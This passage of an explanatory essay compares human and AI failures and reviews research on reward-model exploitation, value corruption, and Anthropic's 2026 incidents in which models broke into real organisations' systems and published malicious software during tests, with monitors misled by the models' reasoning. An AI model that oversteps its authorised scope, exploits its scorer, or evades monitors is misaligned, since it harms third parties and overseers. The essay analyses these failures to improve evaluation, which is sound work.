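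The laboratory searches are probably closer to the first case, because in most of them researchers computed attacks on networks and hoped they would also work on people.

People have long searched for one another's weaknesses. Fraudsters, magicians, advertisers and game opponents gain from finding a trick that works, and they can reuse it on many people. They have found plenty, including illusions, false urgency and products that are hard to stop consuming. If a simple, visible trick could make almost anyone mistake a house for a road, someone would probably have found and used it by now.

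This long search provides much less evidence about patterns of tiny changes across thousands of pixels, which nobody could have designed by hand. The people it tested could also learn and warn others, so it is a good guide to how people hold up in ordinary life but shows little about what an attacker could do to a person whose memory could be reset. An agent that stops learning once it is in use lacks this protection, so its greater exposure to repeated attacks is a real weakness even if the comparison of underlying abilities is unfair.

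### A checklist for comparisons

Before reading much into a difference between human and machine failures, it helps to check five things:

1. **Same task:** both have to do the same thing, with materials that weren't selected to suit one of them.
2. **Same information:** both get equivalent instructions, examples and views of the situation.
3. **Same time and practice:** both have comparable time to respond, and the comparison takes earlier experience into account.
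4. **Same search effort:** the attacker has looked equally hard for each one's weaknesses.
5. **Same scoring:** the same behaviour counts as a failure for both, and every problem has a solution.

Blüml and colleagues tested people and agents on the same altered Atari games and scored them with the same formula. But people could read about the changes, and the agents had practised the original games for far longer. Neither side faced changes chosen to hurt it most. Many of the changes made the games simpler by human standards, though, so the study may overstate how much better people cope with change in general.

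## What does a failure no person would make show about an AI system?

Even when a comparison meets all five of these conditions, an agent may fail in a way no person would. In Freeway, for instance, an agent that regularly crosses a busy road may fail to cross when every car is parked. An observer might conclude that the agent doesn't understand the game, or that something so easily confused can't be dangerous. Someone else might reply that people make silly mistakes too. All three conclusions are partly right, but the failure alone doesn't fully support any of them.

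### "It fails absurdly, so it does not understand"

A failure can be good evidence that a system lacks a particular concept. Suppose the delivery robot stops for people who stand in its way, but drives at a man sitting on the pavement. Its engineers then test it in good light with people who are crouching, lying down or using wheelchairs. If it stops for none of them, it has probably learned to avoid tall, upright shapes and has no concept of a person. Thousands of successful stops for standing pedestrians don't count against this, because a robot that only avoided tall, upright shapes would stop for them too.

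If the robot fails only at dusk, a poor camera is a more likely explanation. Whatever the cause, the failure is very weak evidence of how well the robot plans routes.

People are tempted to draw wider conclusions about a system from one such failure because human skills tend to go together. Someone who can't add 7 and 5 almost certainly can't do long division, since people learn long division by way of addition. A trained system's skills needn't depend on each other in this way. FAR AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, notes in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go, struggles with positions that require careful counting. It still plays at a superhuman level against ordinary opponents, although opponents trained to exploit it can beat it.

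FAR AI also considers the broader inference that these weaknesses may show that current systems provide only a "facsimile of intelligence", and that AI able to transform society is still decades away. It finds this plausible but is deeply uncertain, partly because people may have adversarial examples that are harder to find.

Events since 2023 have weakened the claim about timing. The best score on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% to 62.7% in about six months, and additional software raised it further. A failure can therefore show what one model lacks, but it doesn't reliably predict how long later models will lack it.

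### "It is brittle, so it is not dangerous"

Serious harm may require a long plan in unfamiliar surroundings, and brittleness makes such a plan less likely to work. An agent that mistakes a new puzzle for Breakout seems unlikely to carry one out. If a plan involves 20 unfamiliar obstacles and the agent has an 80% chance of getting past each one, it gets past all of them only 1.2% of the time.

But if a thousand copies of the agent each try once, about 12 will succeed on average. This assumes that nobody intervenes and that the copies fail independently, since extra attempts don't help if every copy fails at the same obstacle. Brittleness gives little protection when nobody notices the failures, but good protection when the first failure alerts people who can stop the other attempts, as when a bank blocks a card after one suspicious payment.

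Many kinds of harm don't require a long plan or unfamiliar surroundings. Someone can misuse an agent within the range of situations where it is very capable. A program that guesses weak passwords is harmful even if it can do nothing else. An agent can also keep its skills while pursuing the wrong goal, as the CoinRun agents did when they jumped over pits on their way past the coin.

Brittleness can also be dangerous, as it is in the robot that doesn't recognise a sitting man. It makes some dangers less likely, such as an agent carrying out an elaborate plan of its own, but makes accidents and deliberate sabotage more likely.

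### "People are brittle too, so there is nothing special to fear"

People have weaknesses that others can exploit, for instance with hidden rewards or misleading web pages. Societies cope by having people check each other's work. It seems reasonable to hope that the same methods would work for AI systems.

These methods work less well when the checkers are copies of one another. Suppose a bank has three clerks check each large payment, and each clerk misses 5% of forgeries. If their mistakes are independent, one forgery in 8,000 gets past all three. If the bank replaces the clerks with three copies of one model that all miss the same 5% of forgeries, one in 20 gets past all three.

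The real difference would be smaller. Clerks with the same training share some blind spots, and copies of a language model can give different answers, because the software usually picks among likely words partly at random. But a forgery that works on one copy has a good chance of working on the others. Attackers can also practise against a model in ways they can't against a person, and clerks who discover the trick can warn their colleagues.

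A company that fixes a weakness in its model can update every copy at once, whereas retraining every clerk might take months. Shared failures are therefore easier to correct once someone finds them, but they can do more damage before then.

Institutions have also had a long time to learn how people fail. Transport regulators limit drivers' hours because people get tired, and companies have one employee order goods and another pay for them because people are sometimes dishonest. No regulator has a rule for an alert driver who swerves off the road when the kerbs are blue, because people don't fail that way. A machine with the same error rate as a person may therefore do more harm, because nobody has built safeguards against its errors.

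### How one model finds another's weak points

Engineers often use one AI model to train or check another, because people can't read everything a model produces. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a sample of a model's answers. Engineers train a second model, the scorer, to predict these ratings, then train the main model to produce answers that the scorer rates highly.

Suppose the scorer should give one point for each correct fact. In the examples that people rated, careful answers often included the words "studies show", so the scorer has learned to add two points each time these words appear:

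| Answer | Correct facts | Uses of "studies show" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 5 | 1 | 7 |
| Hasty | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Repetitive and empty | 0 | 10 | 20 |

The scorer ranks the careful answer above the hasty one, so a test on ordinary answers would probably not reveal the flaw. But training moves the main model towards answers that score higher. If the main model starts to repeat the phrase, its reward goes up, and it may end up producing the empty answer.

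FAR AI argues that this is a general problem for plans that use AI systems to help make other AI systems safe. Training is a search for high scores, including those the scorer gives by mistake, so the main model can learn to exploit these mistakes even if neither it nor the engineers intend to fool the scorer. This is similar to training an adversarial policy against the scorer.

FAR AI rated the risk as high when a helper model provides the main model's rewards. It rated the risk as low to medium when the main model only imitates examples, because fooling a helper then brings it no reward. However, imitation limits the main model to roughly human performance.

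It also gave a low to medium rating to tools that only inspect or test a finished model. Those tools don't provide rewards, but if engineers keep adjusting a model until it passes a test, they may select a version that passes because of a flaw in the test.

FAR AI subjectively estimated a 20% chance that researchers would solve adversarial robustness before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that they would solve it only afterwards, and a 35% chance that they never would. It favored designing safety methods that still work when some of the models involved have weaknesses, since a decade of work on removing the weaknesses had made only modest progress.

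### Whether human correction is enough

A reader of FAR AI's argument replied that the scorer only has to be right about the kinds of answers the main model currently produces, not every possible answer. If the main model starts to write "studies show" ten times in an answer, people will rate those answers badly, and engineers can retrain the scorer on the new ratings. The main model may then exploit another flaw in the scorer, which people correct the same way.

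In this view, a weak scorer makes training more expensive because it needs more human ratings, but it doesn't necessarily make the resulting system unsafe. The reader had the impression that larger models need fewer examples to learn what people want, so the cost should fall.

The number of corrections needed depends on how much the scorer learns from each one. If it has 20 separate flaws and each correction removes one, 20 corrections are enough. But if each correction covers only the exact combination of flaws that people saw, there are 2²⁰ − 1 combinations to correct, or about a million. Image classifiers give some reason for concern, since networks trained on attacks are harder to fool but still have many adversarial examples.

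Engineers could reduce the risk by returning the main model to an earlier version whenever people correct the scorer. This would remove the behavior the main model had learned from the flawed scores, and the scorer would only need to avoid being exploited the same way twice.

Correction also requires people to recognise bad answers. A stock phrase repeated ten times is easy to spot, but a plausible false claim in a long technical argument is much harder. If people rate such a claim highly, further ratings make the problem worse.

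### Weak points in human overseers

Human judgement about what is good might fail in the same way as a scorer's. Wei Dai observes in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* that machine learning systems tend to have trouble with adversarial examples and changed conditions, and he sees no reason to expect human values to be different. He worries that even an AI system that is trying to help might unintentionally corrupt its users' values, for instance by presenting them with choices or arguments unlike any that people have had to judge before.

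It is unclear what it would mean for someone's values to be mistaken. One answer is that people may react consistently and thoughtfully in familiar situations but almost arbitrarily in very strange ones. In that case, an AI system that treated an arbitrary reaction as what the person really wanted would not be serving anyone.

A researcher who discussed the idea with Dai thought the analogy was weaker than it looks. People's quick judgements may well be wrong in unfamiliar surroundings, but they can also reason explicitly and notice when they are unsure. Explicit reasoning has continued to work in laboratories, cities and space flight, which are unlike the conditions people evolved in. By contrast, adversarial examples for image classifiers are pictures that the classifier gets wrong even though they are almost identical to ones it gets right.

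This is a substantial reply, but explicit reasoning has also led people to bad conclusions. Cult members have given up their possessions, and sometimes their lives, for beliefs they could defend at length. Intuition can check reasoning, as when someone follows an argument for killing a group of people but refuses to act on it because it feels wrong. But intuition and reasoning can also err in the same direction, especially if the person wants the conclusion to be true.

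The physicist's success may also be a poor guide to how well an overseer will do. A training process may favour whatever arguments overseers wrongly accept, whereas nothing selects natural phenomena to mislead physicists. In his talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, Sohl-Dickstein says targeted manipulation of people is one of his biggest medium-term fears about AI.

AI systems have already been more persuasive than expert debaters in text conversations, although most of the effect faded within about ten months. That fading would give little protection if a mistaken rating goes into a model's training data the day it is made, because the rater may change their mind too late.

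### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

A recent case shows how hard it can be to classify a failure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) reports that three of the company's models broke into the systems of three real organisations during tests in which each model had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information.

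The instructions told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but didn't say which systems they were allowed to attack. A mistake in the set-up meant the models could actually reach the internet. They were also running without the additional safeguards Anthropic uses in its public products.

In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment. Its researchers had replayed parts of the incidents many times, with and without changes to what the model had seen:

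| Model | What its written reasoning stated | What it did | What the replays showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The target was a real company but part of the exercise | Continued its attack in all four runs | It attacked much less often after clues that nobody had authorised the attack |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The internet was simulated | Published malicious software, which ran on 15 real systems | It carried on despite stronger signs of a real internet, but mostly stopped when a message stated this outright |
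| Internal research model | The internet was a sealed copy | Broke into other organisations' systems, then stopped on recognising a real company | It stopped in only 5.5% of unaltered replays, but always when its reasoning began by stating that the target was real |

The case combines several of the problems above. These models misjudged a situation their developers hadn't anticipated but were still capable enough to do harm, mostly with basic techniques. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by July had not noticed the break-ins. All four runs of Opus 4.7 ended in the same mistake, a small example of copies failing together.

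### Misreading or disregard

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. The models had false information, and simulated tests often include realistic details, so a realistic target didn't prove that they had left the simulation.

The internal research model fits this explanation best. After it lost contact with its original target, it spent a long time testing whether the internet was real. The evidence was mixed, including genuine security certificates but also replies that seemed to arrive too quickly. When Anthropic replayed this period, the model concluded in 75% of the replays that the internet was simulated. When researchers gave it a way to end the task if the environment had failed, it always gave up within four turns of losing its target, which suggests that it had kept going partly because it had no way to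 stop.

A fourth incident, found later, gives similar evidence. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible and tried to quit eight times. After failing to quit, it attacked a real system that it apparently took to be part of the exercise.

Mythos 5's failure is harder to explain as a simple misreading. During the run, the model clearly described only 1% of the evidence as a sign of the real internet. When separate copies saw each piece of evidence on its own, they judged that 79% of it came from real systems. The model could recognise the signs, so this absurd failure doesn't show that it lacked the concept.

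The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the separate copies had not seen the earlier context, including the statement that there was no internet access. Someone who trusts that statement might reasonably start by giving only a 1% chance that the internet is real. One clue that is four times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation raises that chance only to about 4%, but five independent clues of this strength raise it to 91%. The clues aren't fully independent, because a very good simulation would produce many of them together. Still, Mythos 5 saw signs that the internet was real over hundreds of actions and never seriously reconsidered.

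The agent's behaviour also depended little on what it wrote about the situation. In replays starting just before it committed to publishing the software, it wrote that the target might be real in about 11% of runs, and in about 88% when the signs of this were stronger. It acted outside the test environment in about 45% of runs in both cases, which looks like disregard for the possibility that the target was real.

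But the model never published the software by the original route after a message stated plainly that the system was on the public internet. In 22% of those runs, it looked instead for a simulated place to publish the software. A model that didn't care at all about real harm would have had no reason to do so.

Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real but assumed, without checking, that the company had agreed to take part. This was reckless, but it didn't break any limit stated in its instructions, and it responded when the researchers added signs that the attack was unauthorised.

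The evidence suggests mostly misreading by the internal research model and carelessness about permission by Opus 4.7. Neither explanation is clearly right for Mythos 5, though the evidence of disregard is strongest for that model. Anthropic withdrew its July explanation and now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness. It also said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they wrote.

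Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which used language models to classify many of the results. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate independently. METR's separate *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) does not settle the question, because it relied only on the company's own risk report.

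Anthropic also tested new monitors, helper models that read another model's reasoning after a run and look for reckless behaviour. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. This shows that a helper can be misled by the same mistaken argument as the model it is checking. It doesn't demonstrate the process that FAR AI described, because nobody had trained Mythos 5 to fool this monitor. Other monitors, which can block actions during a run, caught the behaviour reliably.

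### What evaluators can do

Evaluators can search for failures instead of waiting for them to turn up in random tests. In the experiment with two spheres, only a search revealed the network's errors. Evaluators should report how much effort they put into a search, because finding no failures means more after a year of searching than after an hour.

A search for failures should cover combinations of conditions as well as extreme values of each. Anthropic had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no intended solution within its scope. If a scenario has ten features that can each be on or off, such as whether the task is solvable and whether the model can quit, there are 1,024 possible scenarios, but six well-chosen ones cover every combination of settings for any two features.

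Evaluators should run each scenario many times, because a model that behaves badly in 5% of runs has about a 60% chance of behaving well in ten runs in a row. In July, Anthropic cited the internal research model's decision to stop as a hopeful sign, but the replays suggested that stopping was rare.

Testers can also make changes that people would find trivial and check whether the agent's behaviour stays the same. For a robot, this might mean painting the kerbs, and for a language model, changing the names in a task or the order of the instructions. Anthropic's researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope shortly before it took a harmful action. It stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder had come three turns earlier. Most people would remember such an instruction for longer.

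The opposite test is to change something that should matter and see whether the agent responds. If a model attacks a system equally often whether the evidence suggests the company is real or fictional, its stated beliefs about the company probably don't explain its behavior. This test is useful because it doesn't depend on the model's account of its own reasons.

Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, where Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated. Because they were right, the test can't show whether they would have stopped on the real internet. Testing them there would risk real harm, so evaluators need to check that a test environment is sealed and monitor it while the model runs.

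Finally, evaluators can report what kind of failure occurred as well as how often. Suppose two delivery robots each fail on 1% of trips. When they fail, one stops and calls for help, while the other keeps driving at full speed. Only the first is fit for a street with people in it, and the failure rate alone doesn't show that.

A useful failure report would state whether the agent lost its skill or used it toward the wrong goal, and whether it changed course once it had correct information. It would also state whether the failure recurs in other copies and whether an attacker could trigger it on demand. These details affect what engineers should do. Better information may help an agent that misread its situation, but an agent that ignored a limit it had recognised needs different training or tighter restrictions on what it can access.
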